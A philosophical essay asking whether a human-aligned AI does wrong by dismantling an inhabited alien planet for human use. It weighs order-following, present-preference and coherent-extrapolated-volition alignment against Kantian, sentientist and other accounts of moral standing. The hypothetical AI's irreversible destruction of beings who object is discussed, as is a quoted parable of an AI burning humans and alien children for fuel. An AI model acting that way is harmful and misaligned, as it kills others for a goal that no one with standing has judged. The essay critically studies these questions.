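# Whether a Human-Aligned AI Acts Wrongly When It Destroys Alien Life, and How Much Alien Suffering Counts

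## The case and the distinctions it needs

The ethics of extraterrestrial life, which some writers call astroethics or astrobioethics, is the study of how humans ought to treat life that arose beyond Earth. Most of its concepts come from animal and environmental ethics. In *The Moral Status of Extraterrestrial Life*, Persson (2012) approached the subject through two old questions of moral philosophy: what something must be like for anyone to have duties towards it, and what has value and of what kind. Philosophers' theories about life on Earth lead to very different conclusions when Persson applies them elsewhere. Some imply that every extraterrestrial environment should be strictly protected, whether or not it is inhabited, and others imply that alien life should have no protection at all.

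Official policy covers only a small part of this question. NASA has rules against contaminating other planets, but Steven Dick, a former chief historian of the agency, noted in Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* that no guidance existed on what to do after finding a microbe. The question is still hypothetical because no one has confirmed life beyond Earth. Hanks's *Could there be life on icy moons in our solar system* (2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that there was no confirmed evidence of life on Jupiter's ocean moon Europa. In the polling behind Durham University's *Could it be aliens?* (2026), only 6.6% of astrobiologists agreed that scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b, where a possible chemical trace made headlines in 2025.

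Writers on the subject mostly imagine human explorers deciding whether to destroy alien life. Suppose instead that the decision falls to an AI surveying a distant planetary system for the benefit of people on Earth. The AI is human-aligned, meaning that its aims match what humans want or value (which could mean following their orders, satisfying their present preferences, or acting on the values they would hold after reflection). One of the planets has life, and the AI can dismantle it, including its biosphere, and put the matter and energy to human use. Humans would be better off. The aliens cannot fight back, and nobody would avenge them. Humans have no use for the aliens and do not care about them, so the aliens have what people call "no human value". If the AI destroys the planet, does it act wrongly?

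The idea that a biosphere is worth dismantling comes from the literature on AI risk. In *But why would the AI kill us?* the AI researcher Nate Soares sets out to explain why an AI indifferent to humans would still destroy them. Part of his answer is that a biosphere contains a lot of energy. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, on an AI that neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The case of the alien planet keeps that reasoning, but the AI dismantles an alien biosphere for the benefit of humans.

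The case stipulates that there is no risk, so nobody can plead self-defence against these aliens, who attack no one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, that self-defence can permit killing an attacker, where this is necessary and proportionate, even though killing would otherwise be an impermissible way to save one's own life. The case also stipulates that humans really do benefit, which distinguishes the destruction from vandalism. The benefit is unspecified and could be anything from a slightly more comfortable civilisation to the survival of the species, and a verdict on one may not apply to the other.

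### What "no human value" could mean

People who say the aliens have no human value could mean that the aliens are of no use to humans, or that humans do not care about them. They could also mean something much stronger, that the aliens contain nothing humans would prize even after learning all about them and thinking it over. It is easy to establish one of these claims and then argue as if another had been established.

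Caring about a being is different from having a use for it. *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (Nautilus, 2017) describes a question that the philosopher Peter Singer likes to ask students. Would it have been permissible for scientists to kill E.T., the stranded botanist of Steven Spielberg's 1982 film, and dissect the body for what would surely be very interesting research? The students unanimously reject the idea. They care what happens to E.T. even though they have nothing to gain from E.T.'s survival and the only proposed use requires E.T.'s death.

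People can also not care about something that they would be bound to value if they knew it better. For example, a species in a dark ocean might have spent a million years composing music in electric fields. No human has detected this music, so no human cares about it, but a human who learned to follow it might think it the best thing anyone ever found. Yudkowsky and Soares have something like this gap in mind in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By "valuable" they do not just mean what people alive this century value, and they count the welfare of minds whose values are nothing like human ones.

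The remaining distinction is between being useful and being worth prizing. Suppose a slime secretes a good antibiotic, so a drug company guards it closely. Once chemists can make the compound themselves, people might examine the slime patiently and find nothing in it that they would miss.

Of the three claims, only the one about reflection looks strong enough to settle the case, but showing that the aliens have nothing humans prize would not establish it. Carlsmith imagines a civilisation of peaceful "paperclippers", who spend everything they have on making paperclips. They don't suffer, but they aren't very happy either, and a human visitor would find little to prize there. Yet Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that a visitor with the power to take over should mostly leave them alone, because a decent agent gives some weight to what others want, even when it is pointless. On that view,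 human values include ways of treating strangers as well as things worth having in the universe, so humans on reflection might still see reason to spare aliens who have no beauty, joy or achievement.

### Four versions of the aliens

Whether the AI does wrong depends heavily on what the aliens are like, and "alien life" could mean anything from a film of cells to a civilisation. Four versions of the case, each labelled with a letter, cover most of the disagreement.

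| Version | The aliens | Feel pleasure or pain? | Reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Microbes | No | No |
| B | Animal-like creatures | Yes | No |
| C | Intelligent beings that suffer | Yes | Yes |
| D | Intelligent beings with no pleasure or pain | No | Yes |

According to Dick, many people expect to find microbes (A) first. The animal-like creatures (B) are comparable to the frogs that Elliott frees from a biology class in the film E.T. E.T. himself is clever and homesick, so he belongs with the intelligent sufferers (C), although the aliens in C may suffer far more than he does, perhaps for a large part of their lives.

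The unfeeling intelligences (D) are harder to imagine. They make plans, keep records, argue with each other and object when they hear about the AI's intentions, but they have never felt pain or pleasure. Carlsmith's paperclippers are similar. Nobody knows whether such beings could exist in biology, though Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligent AI would not necessarily be conscious, and an unconscious one would resemble the D aliens in silicon. On Earth, everything that can plan and object can also suffer, so we need the D aliens to ask whether a being's objections matter apart from its suffering.

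B and C have *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and A and D lack it. Some writers use the word more loosely. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) defines sentient beings as those that have conscious experiences, which would include a D alien who sees colours and hears sounds without liking or disliking any of them. The narrower sense fits questions about suffering better. *Suffering* is experience that feels bad to the one who has it, so it differs from both damage and avoidance. A bacterium that swims away from acid may be responding without feeling anything, as a thermostat does.

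### Bad outcomes, wrong acts and blame

A *bad outcome* can occur without an agent causing it. If a passing star had scorched the planet before the AI got there, the creatures on it would have fared just as badly, but nobody would have done anything wrong. A *wrong act* is something an agent ought not to do, all things considered.

An act can perhaps be wrong without wronging anyone. To *wrong someone* is to fail in a duty owed to that being, who then has a complaint that no bystander has. Someone who burns the only copy of a great poem by a forgotten poet may well act wrongly, but does not wrong the poem. This distinction matters most for the microbes. If nothing can be good or bad from a microbe's own point of view, then the AI cannot wrong it, and anyone who still objects to the destruction must find the wrong somewhere else, such as in the loss to future biologists or in the loss of the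 microbes themselves.

*Blame* is a separate question, because it depends on what the agent knew or could have found out, and on whether it could have acted otherwise. Suppose the AI runs every test it has, finds only bare rock, and dismantles a planet with a C civilisation ten kilometres below the surface. The outcome is dreadful, but the AI is hard to blame. Philosophers disagree about whether the act was wrong, since some judge acts by the facts and others by the evidence the agent had. A machine may also never be a fit target for blame, in which case the blame would fall on the people who built it and sent it out, or on nobody. Whether a machine can be blamed does not affect whether the killing is permissible.

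### Standing, reasons and value

A being has *moral standing* when its interests count morally for its own sake, and philosophers call such a being a *moral patient*. 1000-Word Philosophy uses the usual example of kicking a stray dog. The dog has no owner to upset, so if the kick is wrong, it must be wrong because of what it does to the dog. A moral patient need not be an agent with duties of its own. Human infants, for example, are moral patients but have no duties.

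Three theories of who has standing recur in writing about alien life. Under sentientism, all and only sentient beings have standing; under biocentrism, every living organism does; and under ecocentrism, wholes such as species and ecosystems do. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) surveys the field and describes sentientism as the majority position, alongside a widespread preference for erring on the side of caution.

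Standing generates a *pro tanto reason*, one that has real force but can be outweighed. Carlsmith applies the term to cases like this one, saying that the aliens' not wanting to die is by itself a pro tanto reason not to kill them. The microbes, and probably the animal-like creatures, have no view about death, so this reason covers only C and D, though others may cover the rest. A reason still matters after it is outweighed. In a well-known example from Joel Feinberg, a backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think this is the right thing to do, and most also think the backpacker owes the owner for the furniture. Similarly, someone who believes that human benefit outweighs the aliens' claim to live would still have to ask whether the AI could have got the same matter from a nearby dead planet.

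The phrase "intrinsic value" is used for both value and moral standing, which are different. Peters (2018), in *Does extraterrestrial life have intrinsic value?*, asks whether explorers who discover a biosphere should treat it as having such value. Answering that requires knowing which sense of the phrase is meant, and Persson has counted five in common use. Three of them matter for the alien planet. Something may have *end value*, which is value as an end, as opposed to *instrumental value*, the value of a tool or a fuel. It may have *objective value*, which exists whether or not anyone is there to value it. Or people may call it intrinsically valuable when they mean that it has *moral standing*.

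A painting can have end value without moral standing, since its owner may love it for itself even though nobody thinks it has interests. Persson argues that alien life-forms without standing could likewise have both instrumental value and end value to beings who have standing, and that this bears strongly on how to treat them. A microbe might therefore be protected because someone values it.

In the case as described, humans do not treasure the alien life. Their indifference removes only the end value that the aliens would have had *for humans*. It does not affect whatever value the aliens have for one another, or their objective value, if such value exists. Philosophers have long disputed whether it does, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) acknowledges in its discussion of what aligning an AI with "values" could mean.

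### Two arguments about the destruction

One argument in the AI's favour is that destroying the B or C aliens could prevent suffering. If their lives contain more misery than happiness, killing them quickly and painlessly would end that misery and prevent later generations from being born into it. The destruction would benefit the aliens in that respect, whether or not it also benefited humans.

An argument on the other side starts from biology and ecology. Life that began independently of Earth's would have its own chemistry, history and web of interdependent organisms, none of which could be brought back. Its destruction would therefore be a grave loss even if no creature on the planet had ever felt anything.

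## Whether being aligned with human values makes the act right

The shortest defence of the AI is that it did what human values require, and doing what human values require is not wrong, so it did no wrong when it dismantled the planet. The argument is valid, but "what human values require" could mean what somebody ordered, what people happen to want today, or what they would want after thinking about it for a very long time, and these can conflict over the same planet. Also, an AI that gets human values exactly right serves humans well, but this makes its act right only if serving humans well is the same thing as acting rightly.

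An example in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) shows the difference between helping someone and acting rightly. Fred wants to murder Steve. Yudkowsky asks whether killing Steve on Fred's behalf would count as helping Fred, and adds that he would not do it in any case, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. The aliens are in Steve's position. Even if someone proved that destroying them helps humans, it would still be an open question whether to destroy them.

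### Orders and present preferences

Some people would call an AI aligned if it follows orders. Suppose a mission controller orders it to clear the planet of alien life and it obeys. If obedience made the act right, destroying the aliens would be right under one controller and sparing them would be right under another, although nothing about the aliens had changed. Hardly anyone thinks an officer's order excuses a soldier who shoots prisoners. If a machine shot them instead, it might deserve less blame than the soldier, but the prisoners would be harmed just as much, and the officer would be, if anything, more to blame, because nobody else in the chain could have refused.

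An order can also go wrong by the standards of the person who gives it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A follows his order without helping him. A controller makes the same kind of mistake by ordering the AI to clear a planet that the controller believes is bare rock, but would be horrified to learn is inhabited.

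An AI that satisfies present preferences does better with the boxes, because it goes by what people want and not only by what they ask for. But in the case described it still destroys the aliens, because people want the energy and have no feelings about the aliens. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* reports a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, so an AI less short-sighted than humans might look after animals well enough. That gives some protection to animals people care about, such as pandas, but none to creatures about which no human has a preference.

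People's preferences have also been badly wrong before. An AI built in 1800 to satisfy the preferences of American voters would have returned escaped slaves to their owners. Yudkowsky expects later generations to judge some common practice today as harshly as we judge slavery, and he suggests keeping chimpanzees in cages as one candidate. If he is right, an AI that takes present preferences as final will act on a mistake of that size, and it could not undo the harm on the alien planet.

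*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, says AI should support "human and ecological flourishing" as well as avoid harm. "Ecological" might include an alien biosphere, and the paper lists moral status among the problems that "strange new minds" will raise. But it explains flourishing in terms such as health, life satisfaction and close relationships, and it says users and communities should decide which goals an AI pursues, though the aliens are not users. The paper is also a research agenda and does not bind any of the companies.

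### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, to avoid locking in the mistakes of whoever builds the AI. By "volition" he means the sense in which Fred wants box B even while he asks for box A. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would want under better conditions. The procedure has roughly four steps.

1. The AI builds a detailed model of the mind of every living human. It changes only the models and leaves the people as they are.
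2. It improves the models. They learn the relevant facts, as Fred would learn which box holds the diamond, and they think for longer and more cleverly. They become more like the people they wish they were, so that a hatred someone would rather not have no longer drives their choices. They also develop in one another's company, because Yudkowsky does not want to know what people would decide alone in a padded cell.
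3. It looks for agreement among the improved models and acts on that. In an illustration from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, nearly everyone would still want not to become paperclips, so the AI prevents that. People would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings, so the AI leaves the toppings to them.
4. It asks whether people would want the AI to extrapolate their wishes in this way at all. If they would prefer another method, the AI adopts it, and if they would prefer no such AI, it shuts down.

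Yudkowsky does not recommend CEV for anyone's first advanced AI, because he thinks it is far too complicated to get right on the first attempt. But CEV is the most detailed account available of what alignment with reflective human values would be, and the alien planet is a good test of it.

The aliens fare better under CEV than under present preferences. The improved humans know everything the AI knows about the planet, including what its inhabitants feel, if they feel anything, and what could never be learned once they are gone. Some people who are indifferent today would object to destroying them. The objectors need not be a majority, since Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled preference of 60%. On Arbital he infers that vegans don't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. In a world with superintelligence, hardly anyone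 would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that cares a great deal should prevail.

The alien planet is a harder case than the animals because humans do gain from its destruction. A minority that wanted to save the aliens would probably win against people who wanted a slightly more comfortable civilisation, but would probably lose against people who needed the planet's energy to survive.

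Yudkowsky's essay also has an example about cheesecake that fits the aliens well. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our wiser selves in the distant future will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. He thinks this would be a bad reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A prediction about minds so far from our own is too uncertain to justify steering everyone towards one particular future, but it can justify a warning. An AI that followed this rule would leave the planet alone if there were a fair chance that wiser humans would treasure what lives there. Later in the essay, however, he treats the rule as only a guess about what would make a pleasant world and no longer insists on building it into the AI at the start, so the aliens could not rely on it for protection.

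The procedure doesn't guarantee that the improved humans will be kind. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. Even after the improvements, 90% of people might happily live in a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. An AI that created such a world would be carrying out CEV correctly, but he asks, "what about being fair to the artificial people who are being hurt?" He proposes extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately and letting them vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI repeats the procedure for everyone but leaves out the parts of people that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down.

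This remedy makes sense only if the outcome of CEV can be wrong and someone can judge what improved humanity wants to be horrible. The contributors who make that judgment are all human, so if the victims were alien rather than artificial, their protection would depend on the contributors being kinder than other people.

### Whose wishes the AI consults

Under CEV, the aliens' own wishes matter only indirectly, as far as the improved humans care about them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky responds to people who want CEV to include more beings, such as all mammals or every intelligent species in the universe.

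One of his answers is that people could be mistaken in thinking that mammals matter. If mammals do matter, the improved humans will see it and the AI will protect mammals anyway, whereas giving mammals a vote from the start would make a mistake permanent. If the improved humans decide against protecting mammals, he says, then protecting them wasn't right. But this last step assumes that nothing improved humans would reject can be right, which is more or less the second premise of the AI's defence, so it cannot also be a reason for leaving the aliens out.

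He also worries that the extrapolated wishes of an alien species might be as foreign to us as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat caterpillars alive. That is a fair worry about giving aliens a share of control over everyone's future, but we can let them live without giving them that control.

His most practical answer is political. If each group argues for its own list of who counts, people will fight over the AI, and "everyone now alive" is a simple line on which they might agree. He adds that other mammals, distant aliens and the dead will not withdraw their support from the project if he leaves them out.

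Yet Yudkowsky includes some people who have no power to object, such as very young children and uncontacted tribes. He says that ignoring them would be the act of a jerk, and that they will be around in the future that the AI shapes. An uncontacted tribe is about the closest human equivalent to the alien planet. The aliens will also be around in that future unless the AI destroys them, so it would be odd not to consult them because they will be absent from it.

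Even drawing the line around living humans requires a definition of "human". *Friendship is Optimal*, a fan-fiction story catalogued on TV Tropes, is about an AI that uploads people's minds to computers and then satisfies their values "through friendship and ponies". Suppose an AI with a similar goal left Earth and met E.T. If its programmers had defined a human by DNA, it would treat both E.T. and the uploaded people as raw material. If they had defined a human as any mind that makes plans and has values, it would keep E.T. alive and give him ponies, though he might not want them. The aliens' survival would depend on a definition that the programmers probably wrote without considering aliens. The intelligent aliens of versions C and D could meet the broader definition, but the animal-like creatures of version B might not.

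Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky's reasons for consulting all of humanity also apply to non-humans. Yudkowsky asks the programmers to be fair, to avoid being jerks and to act as they would wish others to act in their place, and none of these reasons is specific to a species. Carlsmith imagines that the programmers already share the world with AIs that have moral standing and human-level intelligence, but very different values. Excluding the AIs "because they're not humans" would be speciesism, which means giving a being less importance because of its species alone. The programmers might instead exclude the AIs because the AIs' values would make the future worse by human standards, but the same reasoning would exclude many humans and, taken to its limit, would leave the programmers consulting only themselves.

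His argument is about minds that humans live alongside, so it needs further support to apply to aliens on a distant planet. Once the AI arrives, it has more power over the aliens than any neighbour ever had, which weakens the objection that fairness holds only between neighbours and that the aliens were strangers. Distance might excuse humans from searching for aliens to consult, but it is a much weaker excuse for an AI already orbiting their planet.

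Moret goes further and proposes a sentientist CEV, in which the AI extrapolates the wishes of every sentient being. He starts from the point that nobody would accept an AI that extrapolated only the wishes of the chief executive of the laboratory that builds it, or only the wishes of men. Those left out would face a serious risk for no good reason, even though the chief executive or men might, on reflection, care about everyone equally. Moret thinks CEV exposes non-humans to the same risk, or a bigger one, since people generally care less about other species than about other people.

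He also replies to Yudkowsky that a non-negligible chance that a creature is sentient is enough to include it, even if we aren't sure it matters. He adds that a predator's strange wishes would carry little weight against those of all its potential victims, who very much want not to suffer. And if simplicity were a good reason to include only humans, he argues, it would be an even better reason to extrapolate only one person's wishes.

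Under Moret's rule, the AI must at each moment serve the sentient beings that exist at that moment. Moret chose this rule to stop the AI from creating billions of easily pleased minds and then serving those instead. It also means that the B and C aliens' wishes count while they are alive, though other beings' wishes can outweigh them. Moret argues mainly from the wish not to suffer, and painless destruction might not violate that wish. The aliens' survival would then depend on whether they also wanted to go on living, and on how the AI weighed that against what humans wanted.

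A reader commenting on the forum version of *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* complained that "sentient" has no clear lower limit and asked about amoebas and ants. The paper does define the word, in the narrow sense that excludes the D aliens, so they get no say even if they object eloquently. But the reader is right that nobody knows where sentience begins, and a rule that includes every creature with a non-negligible chance of being sentient could include a great many.

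Moret himself isn't sure that anyone should try to build an AI designed to care about every sentient being. Such an AI could do more damage if it went slightly wrong, for example by creating vast numbers of digital minds and failing to notice that they were suffering. People who prefer ordinary CEV might also fight the proposal and leave non-humans worse off. These are good reasons to be cautious about building it, but they don't show that humans were entitled to leave the aliens out.

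### Whether human values already cover the aliens

A defender of CEV could reply that the aliens don't need a vote, because humans who thought it over would protect them anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view. In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, they write that their love for friends and neighbours doesn't feel so different from their love for the strange minds that humanity might build or meet among the stars. They call such values cosmopolitan, and they see no conflict between having these values as humans and directing them at others.

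They also think that most possible minds would lack these values, which is partly why they fear a superintelligent AI that does not share them. The companion includes a parable Soares wrote in 2023, in which an AI burns every human for fuel, then travels to other stars and burns young alien civilisations and "all the alien children". It uses the energy for elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. The AI in our case does much the same to its planet, but humans enjoy the results. Soares evidently regards the deaths of the alien children as a horror in themselves, apart from the waste, and it is hard to see how human enjoyment would make them acceptable.

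People with values like these could even reasonably prefer sharing a galaxy with aliens to having it to themselves. They would control fewer stars, but they would have neighbours with another history and other ideas of what is fun. If so, the benefit of dismantling the planet would have to exceed what humans would lose by never getting to know anyone on it.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a "sort of person" who has read enough science fiction to feel betrayed by the idea of humans enslaving machines that think and feel, and most people may not be like that. Moret cites psychologists who found that people show more consideration for those who are close and similar to them, and an alien in another planetary system would be about as distant and different from us as anyone could be. He also points to the enormous suffering that humans inflict on farmed animals for the sake of taste.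 If men had treated everyone else this way, he says, we would trust an AI that consulted only men even less than we do now, and he thinks we should draw the same conclusion about an AI that consults only humans when its actions affect other species.

It is debatable how much weight to give factory farming as evidence here. It shows how people behave when the product is cheap and the victims are out of sight, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is meant to correct for that kind of ignorance and self-deception. Moral concern has also widened greatly in the past. Yudkowsky points out how much of the America of 2000, including its laws on race, would have horrified Americans in 1800. Singer's students would not let scientists dissect E.T., but E.T. is easy to love. A better test would be a creature that looked like wet gravel and signalled its pain in infrared, and there is less reason to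 be confident that humans would protect it.

Even a cosmopolitan who cares about every conscious mind in the universe might let some of the aliens die, because caring about conscious minds doesn't tell anyone which creatures have them. Carlsmith has the impression that Yudkowsky thinks consciousness is unusually rare and doubts that pigs are conscious. A cosmopolitan who held that view of pigs could approve of destroying the B aliens without feeling guilty.

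The first premise of the AI's defence is therefore a guess about what people would be like at their best. If they would protect the aliens, an AI that destroyed them has misread human values, and the defence fails. Otherwise, the AI has done what human values require, but the defence must still show that this makes the act right.

### What "wrong" means

Moral realists think that some acts are wrong whatever anyone believes or wants. If they are correct, human values are at most evidence about right and wrong, and probably not the best evidence when humans stand to benefit. An alien's complaint about the destruction would be true or false regardless of human values, and humans could be wrong to reject it even after perfect reflection. Moret accepts that neither ordinary CEV nor his own version would necessarily arrive at the moral truth, if there is one. But the alien's complaint could also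 be false, because the moral truth might favour humans.

Relativists think that "wrong" always means wrong by some set of standards, usually a society's, and that no set is uniquely correct. Some apply the standards of the agent's society. The AI presumably answers to human standards, so on this version it acted wrongly only if those standards condemn what it did. Others apply the speaker's standards. If a C alien says "this is wrong" and a human answers "no, it isn't", both statements are then true because they rest on different standards, and the humans would have no reason to stop.

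But a society's standards can protect those its members don't care about. Few people care about any particular stranger in a foreign city, yet they accept a rule against killing strangers. If the human rule against killing the innocent does not mention species, an alien could cite it in a complaint against humans, and a relativist would have to take that complaint seriously.

Yudkowsky's own view is harder to classify. He says on Arbital that when we ask what is right, we are asking what idealised versions of ourselves would want if they knew every fact and argument, fully understood their own minds, and had no weakness of will. This resembles relativism, but on his account the meaning of "right" does not change when people's desires do. If a drug made everyone want to commit murder, murder would still be wrong, because "wrong", as we use it now, refers to what our present minds would reject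 on reflection. An alien's nearest equivalent of the word would refer to what alien minds reject. A human and an alien arguing over the planet might then mean different things by "wrong", like a Londoner and a Texan arguing over whether a football player may carry the ball.

On this view, the aliens' complaint matters to what is right only to the extent that people, on reflection, would give it weight. If people on reflection would want to be fair to strangers, then killing the aliens is wrong, even if the aliens shared no human value and would have done the same to us. If people would not want that, the complaint may still be true in the aliens' own vocabulary, but it has no bearing on what is right.

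Many people will find this too convenient for the humans, since it makes the aliens' protection depend on a fact about human psychology. Yudkowsky replies in the 2004 essay that any claim about what we should care about comes out of a human brain and has a physical cause, and that this doesn't make what the claim is about less valuable. This is a good answer to someone who fears that morality loses its worth once we know where it came from, but it does little to answer a realist, who can agree that our moral beliefs come out of human brains and still hold that they can be wrong, just as our beliefs about arithmetic can be.

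The AI's defence has a gap even if Yudkowsky is correct about what "right" means. What is right for a speaker depends on what that speaker would want on reflection, whereas CEV is based on the agreement among everybody's reflections, which can be different. In the example of the slave-owning majority, a member of the minority would be correct to call the result wrong, although the AI had carried out its instructions perfectly. Similarly, a person who would object on reflection to what the AI did on the alien planet could truly say that it did wrong, even though it did exactly what humanity as a whole wanted.

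Some people who work on alignment would rather make no claims about right and wrong. In the comments on *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, a critic objects that human value is not the same as the good or the right. The post's author replies that alignment should set those disputed ideas aside and ask what an engineer would call good design, with the whole of humanity as the customer. That may be a sensible way to build an AI, but anyone who takes this approach has given up the second premise, because a system can satisfy its customer and still wrong others.

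### Who answers for the destruction

If the act was wrong, responsibility depends partly on which kind of alignment the AI had. If it followed an order, the obvious people to blame are the controller who gave the order and whoever built a machine that would obey it. Yudkowsky imagines giving Fred a genie that warns him about a dangerous wish but grants it when he insists. He sees little moral difference between murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet, so the blame falls on whoever gave Fred the genie. The case against whoever supplied the AI is stronger, because the aliens, unlike Fred, made no wish.

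When an AI follows CEV, no actual person decides what it does, so humanity doesn't decide either. The AI consults improved models of people, most of whom have never heard of the planet. It would be unfair to blame a schoolteacher in Lima for what her idealised self would have approved. She may owe something if she later benefits from what the AI did, as the backpacker owes the cabin's owner for the furniture, but that debt is separate from blame for the act.

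The makers are in a different position, because they chose whom the AI would consult. Moret, following the risk researcher Seth Baum, argues that designers cannot leave this choice to the AI, since it needs some set of wishes to start from. They must also decide how it identifies those wishes and combines them. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also considers appointing a Last Judge, a person who would see what the AI was going to do and could answer only yes or no. A judge who saw the burning planet and answered yes would share the blame with the makers, and would have less excuse than they do because the judge saw the result in advance.

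Whether the AI itself is to blame depends on whether it could have done otherwise. An AI able to work out what billions of people would think after long reflection must understand the objections to killing the aliens at least as well as any human. But it may be unable to act on those objections if its makers gave it no aim except to carry out what those people would conclude.

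## Which aliens have moral standing

Whether killing an alien wrongs it depends on what the alien is like. Some philosophers think that to be wronged it must be able to reason, some think it must be able to suffer or enjoy things, and a few think it only needs aims of its own, whether or not it feels anything. The intelligent aliens in version C, which can suffer, meet all of these conditions, so the disagreement is about the animal-like creatures in version B and the unfeeling intelligences in version D. Microbes and ecosystems would need a different sort of argument.

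The D aliens, which have never felt pleasure or pain, might still have conscious experiences, such as seeing a sunrise or following a colleague's argument. Or they might plan and argue without experiencing anything, as a calculator does sums.

### Reason

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant denies that morality rests on human nature. He says the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, because a rule that depended on human feelings could be a sensible policy for humans but never a moral law. He also holds that morality protects rational beings of any species. They are persons, and nobody may use a person merely as a means. Beings without reason are things, which have worth only as means.

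Kant argues, roughly, that a moral law requires something that has worth in itself. If everything had worth only because somebody wanted it, as a diamond does, no command could bind people regardless of what they wanted. Every human already regards her own existence as having worth in itself, on the ground that she is rational. A rational alien has the same ground for regarding its own existence this way, so a human cannot consistently treat the alien as a mere means to her ends. The argument assumes that there is a law binding on everyone. Kant tries to prove this later in the book, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, the proof appears to fail, and his followers are still trying to repair it.

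If the argument works, the AI wrongs the C aliens. Kant says that people who attack the freedom or property of others ignore the requirement that their victims be able to share the aim of the action, and the C aliens could hardly share the aim of turning their planet into electricity for somebody else. Kant's rule also requires treating persons as ends, so clearing the aliens away to get the matter underneath them violates it even if the AI does not use the aliens themselves.

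On Kant's view, the D aliens would seem to do at least as well. He even says that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, and the D aliens nearly are. But he may have doubted that they could exist. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, cites a lecture in which Kant says that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know about everything but would not be moved by any of it. Kant also bases a being's standing on its capacity to lay down moral principles and follow them, so cleverness is not quite enough. An alien that could design a bridge but could never understand a promise, for example, might not qualify.

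Smith (2014), in *Manifest Complexity*, also starts from reason, but with aliens in mind. At a NASA working group on the ethics of astrobiology, a rabbi asked Smith, "Why reason instead of love?" Smith eventually answered that reason, flexible social life and culture evolve together, and that together they give a being full moral value. Some evidence for this link comes from Earth, where animals with large brains for their size tend to have complex social lives, and where dolphins' relative brain size rose sharply at about the time they became social. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this link elsewhere, since a species of solitary reasoners would lose out to one whose members could coordinate and pass on what they had learned.

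Smith infers that any species capable of thinking about ethics will have all three traits and will believe that such species come first. Smith concedes that universal agreement would not make the belief true, but it might be as close to objectivity as anyone can get. This is a rather weak kind of objectivity, because the species that agree are the ones the belief favors, and nobody can ask the creatures it ranks lower.

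Even if the three traits always evolve together, we can't infer from that which of them matters. A mind the size of an ocean that had always been alone on its planet could reason, but it would have no society or culture. Smith would protect a human castaway who will never see another person, because the castaway belongs to a social species, but the ocean mind would not belong to one. Smith expects such beings to be rare, but their rarity would not make it any better to kill one.

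On Smith's theory, the AI may kill a C alien only when it could permissibly kill a human. The same should hold for the D aliens, who keep records and argue with each other. Smith would extend the rule to truly intelligent machines.

The B aliens are the hard case for both philosophers. Smith gives some intrinsic value to creatures that, like dogs, could take part in a society of reasoning beings, but ranks their interests below the essential interests of those beings. On this view, killing such a creature for sport would be wrong, but might be obligatory if it significantly advanced science. Animals with only rudimentary nervous systems have no intrinsic value. So if two creatures could suffer equally, one that could learn to live with humans would have a stronger claim than one that couldn't tolerate company, which is odd if the question is whether what happens to them matters.

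Kant gives the B aliens even less. Levine's *Korsgaard on animals and ethics* quotes his remarks on a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant says that the man fails in no duty to the dog, since the dog cannot judge, but that he damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* explains that Kant thought anyone who believes in duties to animals has mistaken a duty *with regard to* them for a duty *to* them.

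Even this indirect protection might disappear on the alien planet. The AI may have no human feelings to stifle, and the people who benefit live in another planetary system and may never learn what it did. If killing the B aliens is wrong only because of its effect on the killer's character, people could avoid the wrong by sending a machine, even though the aliens would still die.

Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, thinks Kant's explanation is incoherent. If animals are enough like humans for someone to be cruel to them, then whatever is wrong with cruelty to humans is wrong with cruelty to animals too. She also argues that Kant's own premises support duties to animals. People who regard themselves as ends make laws for themselves, which takes reason, and treat their own good as worth pursuing. The only ground for the second is that things can be good or bad for them, which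 is equally true of a B alien. So a follower of Kant can accept that only rational beings have duties and still hold that they owe some of those duties to creatures that cannot reason.

### Pleasure and pain

Singer's students agreed that scientists should not dissect E.T., but they may have been protecting him because he is intelligent. In his essay for Nautilus, Singer argues that any intelligence threshold for moral standing would also exclude human infants and people with profound intellectual disabilities, whose interests surely count. Korsgaard agrees with Singer that animals have standing, but she rejects this kind of argument. She says an infant is a rational creature at an early stage of life, not a different kind of creature. Her reply would establish that infants have standing, but it gives no reason to ignore pain in a creature that will never be rational.

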